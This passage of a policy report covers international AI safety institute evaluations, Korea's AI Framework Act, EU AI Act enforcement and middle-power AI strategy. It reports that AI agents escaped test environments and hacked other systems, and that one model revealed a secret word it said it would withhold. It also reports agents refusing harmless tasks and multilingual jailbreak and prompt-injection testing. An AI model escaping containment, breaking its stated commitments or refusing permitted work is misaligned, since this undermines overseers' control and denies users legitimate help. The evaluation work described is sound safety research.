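The members ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The second and third each had a separate part on hacking.

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024: general ability | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
| February 2025: safeguards | Singapore, Japan | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts, ten languages |
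| February 2025: hacking | Britain | Mistral Large | 40 agent tasks, 13,000 prompts from a French test set |
| July 2025: data leaks and fraud | Singapore | One closed, one open-weight | 156 agent tasks in each of nine languages |
| July 2025: hacking | Britain | Two open models | 119 agent tasks |

The network's first exercise is the best evidence of whether institutes can rely on each other's results. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how three institutes gave Llama the same mathematics problems. Singapore first reported a score of 89.9 percent, and the United States reported 96.4. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on how long the model could reason. Singapore's corrected score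 was 96.2, and Britain's was 94.8. A 6.3-point error matters a lot because the gap between two models can be smaller than that. CAISI found a gap of only two points between GLM-5.2 and Mythos on graduate science questions.

The teams also got different results on reading comprehension, where the model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. This time the difference came from prompting rather than a mistake. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent time improving their instructions, while the other two teams used basic prompts. The American score is closer to the model's best performance, but a ministry that saw only the three numbers might think they came from different models.

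The second exercise produced the finding, described earlier, that safeguards vary by language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's, and that no language was more than about 15 points behind English. Acceptance was lowest for prompts that tried to bypass the safeguards, with at least one of the models giving acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

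The automatic grader disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers, 15 percent of Telugu answers and 6.7 percent of Korean ones. The disagreement arose most often when the grader accepted answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, one user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model mentioned legal considerations but explained what kind of sample the test would need, and the grader passed the answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the method for the hacking part but gives no scores for it.

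In the third exercise, agents had to refuse fraudulent requests and avoid leaking private data. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 percent for the closed model and 23 percent for the open one. The failures include more than unsafe behavior, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or carrying it out badly. In English, about 30 percent of harmless tasks failed in execution. The automatic graders did worse than before, disagreeing with humans in 15 to 41 percent of cases depending on the grader and the language.

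Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests with different settings to learn which affected the score. The choice of test set mattered far more than any setting. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly raised scores, and ten attempts per task gave little more certainty than five. These results don't show that an institute with five servers can run shorter tests on stronger models, because the models tested were weak and had stopped making progress. Mythos was still improving at 100 million tokens when Britain tested it in 2026.

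After the first exercise, one institute usually ran most of the tests and the others checked the output, although Japan and Australia each repeated the second exercise in one language. Dividing the work this way saved time, but it means the Network has done little to test whether institutes working separately now reach the same result. Korea's institute needs to know that if it wants other countries to accept its findings.

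### What the smaller members contributed

In the first exercise, the Americans found that Llama did much worse in Kiswahili and Yoruba than in English. But they had given the model worked examples only in English, which may have made the gap look larger. The members concluded that they needed native speakers to design such tests, and they had native speakers for the next exercise.

Korea's institute studied prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions meant to override the model's own. In 127 cases, the model's Korean and English answers differed in substance. The attack succeeded only in Korean in 98 of these and only in English in 29. That split is far too uneven to be chance, although imperfect translation may explain some of it. The team also found that its four reviewers often disagreed, and that the same reviewer sometimes reached a different verdict on a second reading.

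Canada's institute checked the Cantonese answers. It also found that a prompt meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was legally flawed, because that copyright has expired in Canada. Japan's reviewers noticed that a model answered 62 percent of one set of Japanese prompts in English. France supplied the 13,000 hacking prompts, and in the third exercise it tried different instructions for the automatic grader.

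The US government could have hired translators for some of this work, but a translator working from a fixed list would be less likely to notice that a request considered harmful in one country is legal in another.

### The guidance and its limits

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement and five open questions that the members published in February 2026. The members agreed, for example, that evaluators should report how uncertain their results are and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They completed their first full guidance document in time for a July meeting in Seoul, held alongside a large machine-learning conference.

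*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers tests that use existing questions and automatic grading. It recommends that evaluators first decide what they want to learn, then check that the questions are neither too easy nor likely to have been in the model's training data. Evaluators should then experiment on two to five questions, use 70 to 80 percent of the questions to improve their prompts, and keep the rest for the final score. Without this separation, they can fit their prompts to the questions and overestimate the model. The paper also recommends comparing the automatic grader with human judgements, keeping full logs and checking for cheating.

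This split is hard to apply to small test sets. Cybench, one of the hacking tests in the joint exercises, has 40 tasks, so only 8 to 12 would remain for the final score, and each could move that score by roughly 8 to 13 percentage points. The document does, however, call the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions matters more.

The advice leaves out most of what makes a frontier evaluation difficult: tests of agents, attempts to bypass safeguards, experiments on how much a model helps a human, the design of new tests and the interpretation of results. It is better suited to the broad surveys that Korea's institute has probably relied on for its 42 evaluations than to the agent tests Kim wants to run. The network's members plan to work on agents next.

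They also could not say what an evaluator with little money should do first, or whether cheaper versions of tests are good practice. France's institute addressed the first question in a separate post, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The post recommends asking which decision a result will inform, then starting with light tests and running deeper ones only if the light tests find something. A team of six could use this advice immediately. For example, if Korean ministries are about to adopt one model, Korea's institute could test it for a month and give twenty others only a brief check.

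*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion post from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, favours publishing an evaluation's purpose and methods in full. It would let evaluators withhold sensitive details, such as test questions about weapons or successful ways round safeguards. Korea's report identifies the models only as A, B and C, and withholding their names is harder to justify on those grounds.

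The guidance is voluntary. It sets out what evaluators "should" do, but the Network cannot inspect their work or penalise them. Governments could still give the guidance some force by requiring it in contracts and refusing to pay for tests that ignored it. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) is meant for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

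### What membership is worth to a small institute

The main benefit is probably practice with people who have made the same mistakes. Singapore's institute found its error in the mathematics test because two other teams had run the same questions and were willing to compare logs. A small institute working alone might have published the incorrect score of 89.9 percent. Taking part is also useful training for a new team, since Singapore gave the other members detailed instructions for judging answers and spreadsheets for calculating the results.

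Membership makes less difference to which tools an institute can use. Anyone can download Inspect, from Britain, or Moonshot, from Singapore, and the guidance is public too. But non-members don't have regular contact with the people who wrote the software.

The Network gives its members some standing. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up institutes since its launch, CEPA reports, but the Network still had its original ten members in July 2026. Korea's institute is named beside Britain's on joint reports, which may help it get meetings with developers but has not yet been enough to get it access to a model before release.

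All the models named in the Network's joint tests were open-weight and already public. The third exercise also included an unnamed closed model, but its report does not describe any special access. The exercises did not create a shared pool of computing power. In the second and third, Singapore ran most of the tests and sent the results to the others, which spares a small institute some cost but doesn't help it run its own tests. The Network also has no authority over governments. Although the United States is a member, the other institutes had no useful warning before Washington cut off foreign access to Mythos 5 in June.

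### Kenya

Kenya shows how membership can help a country with few resources take part in joint work. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute, but the joint reports credit some of the work to "Kenya AISI". These descriptions could both be accurate if Kenya AISI was a small team without an organisation of its own. Stephanie Kasaon, who contributed to both joint reports, also co-wrote the 2025 paper, which lists her affiliation as AI Action Lab.

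The Kenyan team judged the Kiswahili answers in the second exercise, work that few other members could have done. The two models' results differed by up to 31 points in some categories. One model said it would not reveal a secret word and then revealed it. The automatic grader wrongly recorded an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as not being a refusal. For the third exercise, the team wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and helped analyse the hacking results.

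In return, Kenya got experience and evidence of how models perform in Kiswahili, which people speak across East Africa. The evidence could help a government that is drafting demanding duties for model providers, because officials can point to particular failures. Membership in the Network has let Kenya take part in other countries' tests, but it hasn't given Kenya the staff and hardware to start its own, which it would need to check whether next year's models still have those failures. Segun and colleagues want an African safety institute and test sets in more than 25 African languages, and they argue that Africans still have little influence over the global agenda.

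### OpenAI's proposal and Korea's offer

In May 2026, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, suggested an international body that could connect CAISI with other countries' institutes and might include China. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that he compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. On 21 September, OpenAI called for common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents, with the United States in the lead, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. 김 reports that the institutes, including Korea's, would use their network to share evaluation results and develop common criteria.

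The proposal's timing was political. Curi (2026) reports in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that it followed talks between the United States and China and came shortly before Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was due to address the United Nations. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in common tests, because a developer would rather satisfy one set of evaluators than several. CEPA warns that competing national standards could leave companies with a confusing patchwork.

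Sharing test results could help South Korea more than any of the Network's work so far. If CAISI or Britain's institute passed on what it had learned about an unreleased model, Korean officials could warn banks before launch without a larger team. But some of those findings are sensitive, and the agreements that give testers access to developers' models probably restrict what they can share. OpenAI could show it was serious by letting CAISI and Britain's institute share their results on its next model with the other members.

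This also poses a risk for Korea, because developers who can point to a shared American result have less reason to let a Korean team test the model directly. Korea would then depend on another government's summary, which might leave out the weaknesses that matter most in Korean. American leadership would also let Washington stop sharing results, much as it stopped access to Mythos 5.

In August, a month before OpenAI's proposal, Kim told the British side, which coordinates the Network, that South Korea would take an active part in an international evaluation system if the institutes ran it together. The condition is sensible, though he gave up nothing by making the offer, because the system does not exist yet. He could make the offer more concrete by volunteering to run the Korean-language part of every joint evaluation before a model's release. That would be useful to the other members and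 give Korea's testers a reason to have access to the model itself.

### Who writes the standards

Some in South Korea worry that whoever owns the technology will set the rules. 김 describes AI safety as becoming a closed league of the companies and countries with frontier models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are already planning their own standards body, and in June OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* described what outside evaluators increasingly need to disclose.

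That list includes the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods for drawing out its abilities and the checks on the results. The advice is good, and much of it matches the Network's. But a company that helps define a proper test of its own models still has a conflict of interest, because it could favour tests for dangers it already knows how to control.

Owning a frontier model seems to matter less inside the Network. The Network's guidance draws heavily on American and British documents, but it also refers evaluators several times to Singapore's software and testing kit. Singapore has no frontier developer, yet it helped lead all three joint exercises. It gained this influence by building usable tools early and then doing a large share of the work. Now that members are turning to agents, South Korea could try the same with Korean-language tests of agents.

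The members' influence over methods has limits. They have agreed on how to calculate a score but not on what score should delay a release, and developers and the US government still make that decision.

China is not a member, although it has its own institute and its companies make the best open-weight models. The Network's members can download and test those models, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but they share no forum with Chinese testers where they could compare methods or ask for early access to a model. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI. In September the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of serious AI accidents, and 김 reports that China had not yet given a clear answer. If China does build a rival group with its own methods,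 Chinese authorities may give little weight to a Korean test of a Chinese model, even if the testers follow the Network's guidance exactly.

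## Can national law change how foreign models are built?

The Network can only advise developers, so a government that wants to require anything of them has to use its own law. South Korea has such a law, and it covers foreign companies. But its largest fine is about $21,000, and the science ministry is mostly holding off on enforcement until January 2027.

### What Korea's AI Framework Act requires

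Most of the Act has little to do with how anyone builds a frontier model. Companies must tell users when a product uses generative AI and label what it produces. Those that supply "high-impact" AI in areas like healthcare, hiring and nuclear power have further duties, such as human oversight and a risk plan. Park (2026) explains in *Challenges in Korea’s AI Framework Act* that the Ministry of Science and ICT has since read this category so narrowly that it contains little besides self-driving cars. Park, who helps draw up the government's AI strategy, is a critic of the Act, but the ministry itself said in a press release on the draft enforcement decree that it had focused on "promoting rather than regulating" (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2025).

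Article 32 is meant for frontier developers. It applies to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure Schwab and colleagues use to define a middle power. The system must also use state-of-the-art technology and be risky enough to have broad and serious effects on human life, physical safety or basic rights. If a system meets all three tests, its developer must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and submit the results to the science minister.

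A few American models are probably covered today. Park cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 about 3.8 × 10²⁶, but calls such figures speculative. Officials would also have to judge whether each model meets the other two criteria. A model as dangerous as Claude Mythos Preview should easily meet both, so whether it is covered would probably depend on its training compute.

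No Korean model had reached the threshold when Park wrote. The government's planned frontier model could be the first, and the state would then supervise a developer in which it owns shares.

Park points out that the Act's threshold does not count the computing a model uses when it answers, on which its abilities now depend heavily. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the American think tank ITIF criticizes the Act as a whole for its "blunt regulatory triggers".

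### Foreign companies and fines

South Korea's AI Framework Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, a company may be covered even if it doesn't sell its system in South Korea, which could give the law a broader reach than the EU's.

Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative, who submits the safety results and deals with the ministry. A company needs one if its total turnover was at least 1 trillion won (about $690 million) in the previous year, its AI turnover was at least 10 billion won, or it averaged at least a million Korean users in the last quarter. A company previously fined under the Act also needs one. The biggest American developers would presumably meet at least one of these conditions.

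If the ministry suspects a breach of Article 32, it can inspect premises, demand documents and order the company to stop or correct its conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum lists fines of up to 30 million won for ignoring such an order, failing to tell users about AI or not appointing a representative. A developer that neglects its risk assessment therefore faces a fine only after an investigation and an order, and the fine would be less than a researcher with a doctorate earns in five months at a Korean state institute. An order to suspend a popular service would worry a developer more, but the same maximum fine applies to disobeying it.

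Even these penalties are mostly on hold. Park reports a one-year grace period, during which the ministry will investigate only serious matters such as deaths or human rights abuses. One lawmaker wanted to postpone enforcement for three years, but her bill failed in committee.

The ministry made Korea's institute responsible for the guideline on how developers should meet Article 32. Park says the ministry softened much of the Act through its guidelines but left the frontier duties largely alone, perhaps because so few companies have to follow them. He also finds the guideline too broad and ambiguous. A further notice for developers above the threshold was out for consultation in the summer of 2026.

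Article 32 requires a developer to give the ministry its own account of the risks, which the institute's six evaluators could compare with what they find in the public version of the model. It doesn't require the developer to hand over a model for testing, so it doesn't solve the institute's problem of access.

South Korea has already acted more forcefully against a foreign AI company under an older law. In February 2025 its privacy regulator announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over possible breaches of data protection law. The suspension concerned how DeepSeek handles personal data, not how it trains its models. But older laws don't always work against foreign companies. In 2023 the Supreme Court cancelled the telecoms regulator's penalty against Facebook for rerouting Korean users' connections, because the law did not cover the harm.

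### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Few other middle powers have tried to bind developers. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, for rules aimed at general-purpose AI. They looked for bans on certain uses or abilities, and for duties to assess large-scale risks, test models or check claims about them, and report serious incidents. Five researchers read the original texts in June and July 2026 and recorded where they had searched and found nothing. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

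Researchers found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of these, or 22 percent, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of the 85. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. A long list of rules can also be misleading. Britain has 44 provisions, 12 of them binding. Those 12 come from laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. South Korea has only 16 provisions, but half of them are binding.

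The gap is widest for evaluation. Of 136 provisions on testing and verification, six are binding. Two of the six cover work by public bodies: the European Commission's checks on certain AI systems and a Brazilian rule on auditing AI in the courts. Schwab and colleagues count only two that require a model's builder to evaluate it, one in the EU and one in South Korea. Under ninety of the 136, organisations are allowed or expected to assess themselves, while thirty provide for assessment by an independent third party. Most of the provisions specify a kind of test without defining a failing result.

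Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Elsewhere, the officials who can issue orders usually work for regulators that predate general-purpose AI, such as financial supervisors, and the people who can test a model work somewhere else.

Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have bills that would require evaluations, but none has passed. Brazil's bill has been before the legislature for more than three years, and two Chilean experts expected Chile's to go no further in its present form.

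These counts cover what the texts require, not what companies do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", so Japan may get more compliance than its lack of any binding provisions suggests. The study also leaves out defence and national security, which may have some of the strictest rules on hacking and weapons. Its categories come partly from EU law, which helps explain why the EU covers them so fully.

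### Does South Korea require developers to test their models?

Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about whether any jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. They write in their abstract that none does, but in their section on evaluation they count Article 30 of Korea's Act as such a duty.

In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's official English version of South Korea's AI Basic Act (2026), Article 30 is titled "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", and Article 32 is titled "Obligation to ensure AI safety". Chambers' legal guide *A New Era for AI* says companies "should also endeavor to obtain" certification for high-impact AI. Companies therefore have a duty to try to get certified, which depends on how a product is used, not on how powerful the underlying model is. The Future of Privacy Forum does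 not list this duty among those whose breach the ministry can investigate.

Article 32 of South Korea's law comes closer to an evaluation duty. It requires frontier developers to assess risks and report the results, and they can hardly assess a model's risks without testing it. But the article does not explicitly require an evaluation, name any test, require an outside evaluator or set a standard to pass. The mistake about Article 30 may have come from translation, since none of the researchers was fluent in Korean and they used AI-assisted translation checked by experts.

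Excluding Article 30, only one of the 136 provisions legally requires a model's builder to test it, and that provision is in the EU's AI Act.

### The EU's powers and the first investigations

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The EU presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Korean threshold, though a developer can try to show that its model is an exception. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore normally have extra duties in Europe and none under Article 32 of Korea's law.

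The EU's code of practice has the most detailed instructions, covering dangers such as weapons and loss of control. It binds only the companies that sign it, and signing does not prove that they have met the law. Only official European standards can create a legal presumption that a company complies, and none yet exists for general-purpose models.

The European Commission became able to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, that the Commission had gained powers to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers.

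| | South Korea | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations, plus two other tests | 10²⁵ operations, unless the developer shows its model is an exception |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce risks, monitor accidents, send results to the ministry | Test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| What officials can do | Inspect premises, demand documents, order changes | Evaluate the model, restrict its sale |
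| Largest fine | 30 million won (about $21,000) | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement | Mostly on hold until January 2027 | Since August 2026 |

The maximum European fine is more than 700 times the Korean one, even for a small company. The AI Office also buys expertise it lacks. METR, the American evaluator, has a contract to help the office assess the risk of losing control of a model, one of five risk areas for which the office sought outside help. A Korean ministry with a small testing team could do the same, although it would compete for the same few evaluators.

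The strongest test of these powers so far may begin soon. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, according to The Next Web, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

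These cases concern how American companies develop and test models before they sell anything to Europeans. If the Commission can make them change those practices, it will have used law to influence how foreign models are built, which no middle power has clearly done. But the companies may have a good defence. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

A promise of better containment would not prove much by itself, because both companies have their own reasons to stop their agents from attacking strangers. It would be stronger evidence if the Commission obtained a change that the company had resisted and that delayed a release or cost a lot of money.

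### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht doubts that the EU can hold foreign developers to rules that seriously burden them. He expects the developers to enlist the US government, and the Europeans to give way because they fear retaliation. He does accept that a law about market entry can in effect be a law about development, since a company that needs the market and can't practically build a separate product for it has to change how it develops its models. He even calls the safety chapter of the EU's code "a very effective implementation tool".

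Leicht thinks this kind of regulation works best when few people are watching. Officials can agree on technical rules, companies build systems to comply, and by the time politicians notice, the rules are hard to remove. In his view, the EU's data protection law benefited from this lack of attention. AI rules no longer can, because governments now see AI as vital to their economies and security, and US officials watch closely for foreign rules on American companies. Leicht concludes that the best period for governing the US from abroad has passed, and he doesn't expect a Democratic president to be much more welcoming.

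Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm. It lets opponents in the United States dismiss safety proposals as "European-style". Middle-power governments have little leverage over Washington, and using it on frontier rules leaves less for their own needs. Advocates who ask them to do so appear to put a global cause ahead of their country, so officials stop listening to them on other subjects. Leicht would rather these advocates helped middle powers manage the effects of AI at home.

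The June cut-off of Anthropic's models supports part of this argument because it makes a threat of retaliation believable. South Korea would be more exposed than the EU because it is a much smaller market.

Leicht's claim about damaged reputations is less well supported. He doesn't measure how much support safety proposals have lost, or how much of that loss is due to foreign laws rather than ordinary American politics. Much of the harm he describes also falls on campaigners rather than states. South Korea's law, at least, doesn't seem to have caused much offence. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act*, a US government guide for American companies, describes it as creating "both opportunities and new compliance requirements". This may be because the law costs American companies so little.

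Schwab and colleagues add that most middle powers have already done much of what Leicht recommends. The great majority of these countries' rules concern how people and organisations use AI rather than how developers build it. This suggests that most governments either share Leicht's doubts or have other priorities. Schwab and colleagues' mapping can't show that binding rules on foreign developers fail, since hardly any country has tried them.

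### One model for every market, or different paperwork

The main argument for the EU's influence is that developers will not want to build a separate model for Europe. Schwab and colleagues cite Iradukunda (2025), who notes that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, not to the products built on it. If a developer has to make a model less willing to help with a weapon, it may be cheapest to sell that safer version everywhere. The code would then set a worldwide minimum standard for the companies that signed it, and South Korea would benefit without doing anything.

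Christoph (2026) argues that a law in one market may change the documents that come with an AI model without changing how the model is built. Data protection law changed practice around the world because companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process data, and they had little reason to keep a weaker system for everyone else. AI companies can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the documents. They might give Europeans a full risk assessment and other customers the legal minimum, since writing a second set of documents costs very little compared with training a model.

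Christoph allows an exception for frontier models, where the law may eventually require changes to the model itself. Even then, the EU would have to specify those changes early enough for developers to take them into account.

Whether a national law changes how foreign models are built probably depends on what it requires. Korea's labelling rule is easy to satisfy locally. According to Park, Google can comply for content viewed inside its chatbot by showing the Gemini name or logo on the screen. The risk report under Article 32 is paperwork, and a developer could presumably reuse much of what it had already written for California or the EU.

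A national rule about safeguards could change a model everywhere or only where the rule applies. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so Anthropic could in principle give Europe stricter filters than the rest of the world. Sorting customers by country is also easier than sorting them by nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June. Developers may still find it simpler to keep one set of safeguards.

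Rules about training are the most likely to spread because they change every copy of the model, as when a developer has to leave dangerous material out of the training data. They would also be the most expensive to obey, so developers would have the strongest reason to ask Washington for help or keep the model out of Europe. Iradukunda's economic argument and Leicht's political one may therefore both be right.

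South Korea would gain most easily by asking developers for the same things as the EU does. A developer that has already tested a model for the AI Office loses little by also sending the results to Seoul. If South Korea demanded a different test, the developer might delay its Korean launch rather than run the test.

### Technical standards as a slower route

A government can also influence testing without ordering developers to act, by helping to write technical standards that companies and regulators later adopt. In November 2025, for example, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) established ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a specification on testing AI systems. ETRI, the parent body of South Korea's AI safety institute, led the work and describes it as the first key international standard on AI testing that South Korea has led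 in the responsible committee.

The ETRI researcher Jeon Jong-hong proposed the specification and edited it with Stuart Reid, a software testing expert whose company began as an ETRI start-up. They adapted standards for testing ordinary software. Under the specification, testers first decide which risks matter most and focus on those. They check the training data for errors and gaps, then test the trained model for accuracy and bias and try inputs designed to deceive it. After release, they keep checking whether the model performs worse as the world changes.

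This describes how to organise tests, and it would suit a hospital system or a loan model well. Part of the work grew out of two South Korean projects on testing AI in medical devices. But a company could follow the whole procedure without learning whether its model can break into a network, unless it had already decided to test for that.

Two planned additions, on testing generative AI and on red-teaming, are more relevant to frontier models. Jeon also edits the red-teaming standard, so South Korea can shape its terms and methods without owning a frontier model. Korea's institute could contribute what it has learned about attacks that work better in Korean than in English.

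ISO cannot require developers to use any of this, but a law or a customer can. ETRI expects its specification to provide methods for the checks that both Korea's Act and the EU's require for riskier systems. The EU could also adopt an international standard as an official European one. A developer that followed it would then be legally presumed to have complied, a benefit the code of practice cannot provide. A method written partly in South Korea could therefore affect how a model is tested in San Francisco, because of European fines rather than Korean ones.

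Standards take too long to write. The first specification took five years, and work on the red-teaming standard began in March 2025 and should finish in December 2027. At the pace Britain's institute estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would double seven times in that period. Rules about planning a test and recording the results could still apply, but any particular task or passing score would probably be out of date before publication.

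## Competing advice on what middle powers should build

Laws and standards give a middle power only slow or partial influence over foreign developers, so its government also has to decide what to build at home. Five proposals from 2026 differ widely on this, largely because they make different assumptions about whether American companies will keep supplying their best models.

### Leicht: build defences and contract for access

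Anton Leicht, who doubts that foreign law can bind American developers, wants middle powers to prepare for AI they do not control. He expects criminals to target rich countries whose governments have paid less attention to AI than Washington has. He thinks those governments should pay for defences because they can't regulate the models, and that rearmament in Europe and East Asia has made such spending easier to justify. He also fears an economic shock. If AI replaces workers, the US government can tax the companies that profit and redistribute the money, but a country that imports its AI cannot easily do this. His remedies include more flexible labour markets and subsidies for junior jobs.

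To secure access to AI models, Leicht proposes that a middle power build data centres quickly and offer the computing power to American AI companies. In return, any model on sale in the United States would also be on sale in that country. He recommends making these deals with companies rather than with Washington, because a company with large investments abroad has a reason to lobby against cutting off access.

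In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht distinguishes three risks for a country that imports AI: the supplier may raise its prices, ration its computing power or cut the country off. Software that lets a ministry switch between models helps with price rises, and buying computing power from several places helps with rationing. As a fallback if the country is cut off, he suggests some secure national computing and a weaker model from a close ally, such as one from Mistral.

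The state's costs could be modest if companies pay for the data centres, though it would still have to provide land and electricity. The plan needs security engineers and people who can write and enforce supply contracts. Most countries have more of these people than frontier evaluators, so the plan should survive continued emigration fairly well. But Leicht worries that a "staggeringly high" number of people who want to help their home countries end up in US-focused work, and he wants funders to create organisations that would employ them at home.

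The June cut-off is the biggest problem for Leicht's plan, because Anthropic opposed the order and still had to obey it. In February, Leicht wrote that a cut-off would destroy the exporting country's credibility for quite a long time. Yet Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide within three weeks, so American officials may conclude that a short cut-off does them little harm. Leicht can reply that he never promised full protection and that his fallback is meant for this situation.

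The economist Cristina Caffarra objects to the trade itself. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) argues that connecting Europe's industry to American models would only deepen its dependence. *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026) makes a similar complaint about helping American cloud companies with energy and permits in the hope of access. Leicht answers that middle powers should keep their models interchangeable and stop foreign buyers from acquiring important manufacturers. That would limit the damage, but a factory that has spent years adapting its machines to one company's model may find it hard to switch.

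### Brookings: keep a choice of suppliers

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that a country whose hospitals, factories and power grids run on foreign AI will struggle to refuse demands from the supplier's government. It criticises governments that only write rules: "Regulation without independent capability is dependence management." It recommends "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers share what requires scale, such as large training runs and computing centres, while each controls how it uses the results. They would still buy American products and adapt Chinese open-weight models, but have enough capacity of their own to avoid relying completely on either.

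Brookings sees the best opening in physical AI, meaning systems that control robots and other machines. American companies are less dominant there than in chatbots, but China accounted for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024. Brookings therefore advises middle powers to concentrate on hospitals, railways, ports and power grids rather than compete on price, because buyers there may reject a Chinese controller however cheap it is. A first project could build on Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and industry.

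Brookings estimates that this would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds can provide tens of billions. It hopes to make up part of the difference through public purchasing. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Committing one percent of that to the coalition's products would guarantee orders worth €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer for the EU's planned AI computing centres. Companies could then borrow against those orders, as Airbus did with its first orders.

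The plan assumes that American supplies are unreliable but will not stop altogether, since Noetra intends to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Of the five plans, this one would need by far the most specialists, presumably thousands across the coalition, and would need to keep them. Noetra's plans run to about 2030, and if a tenth of its staff left each year, a third of the original team would be gone within four years. Brookings counts talent among the coalition's strengths but says little about how to keep it. The people who train the models would be harder to replace than engineers who know a particular factory, and they may also be more tempted by jobs in San Francisco.

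The coalition might never form. *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*, from the American think tank GMF, reports that the US defence official Elbridge Colby wrote in July that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment. Colby has an interest in saying so, but Brookings lists many of the same difficulties: EU members compete over where to put computing centres, Japan and South Korea have unresolved worries about sharing technology, and Washington could restrict chips in response.

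Brookings replies that a few governments and companies should start with one funded project, firm orders and clear responsibility for delivery. It contrasts Airbus, which had all of these, with Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative that spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American companies. This is a good answer to the problem of organisation, but it leaves open where the missing money would come from.

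### Chatham House: four routes to more control

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI", meaning the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests. It regards dependence on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable and describes four ways to gain some control despite it.

A country can specialise in something others need. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and South Korea's memory industry gives it a similar but less exclusive position. Chatham House suggests using such a strength to bargain for guaranteed long-term access to models. It also warns against losing control of these strengths, citing DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for more than $500 million. Britain lost control of an important laboratory even though many of its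 researchers stayed in London, so policies against emigration would not have prevented the loss.

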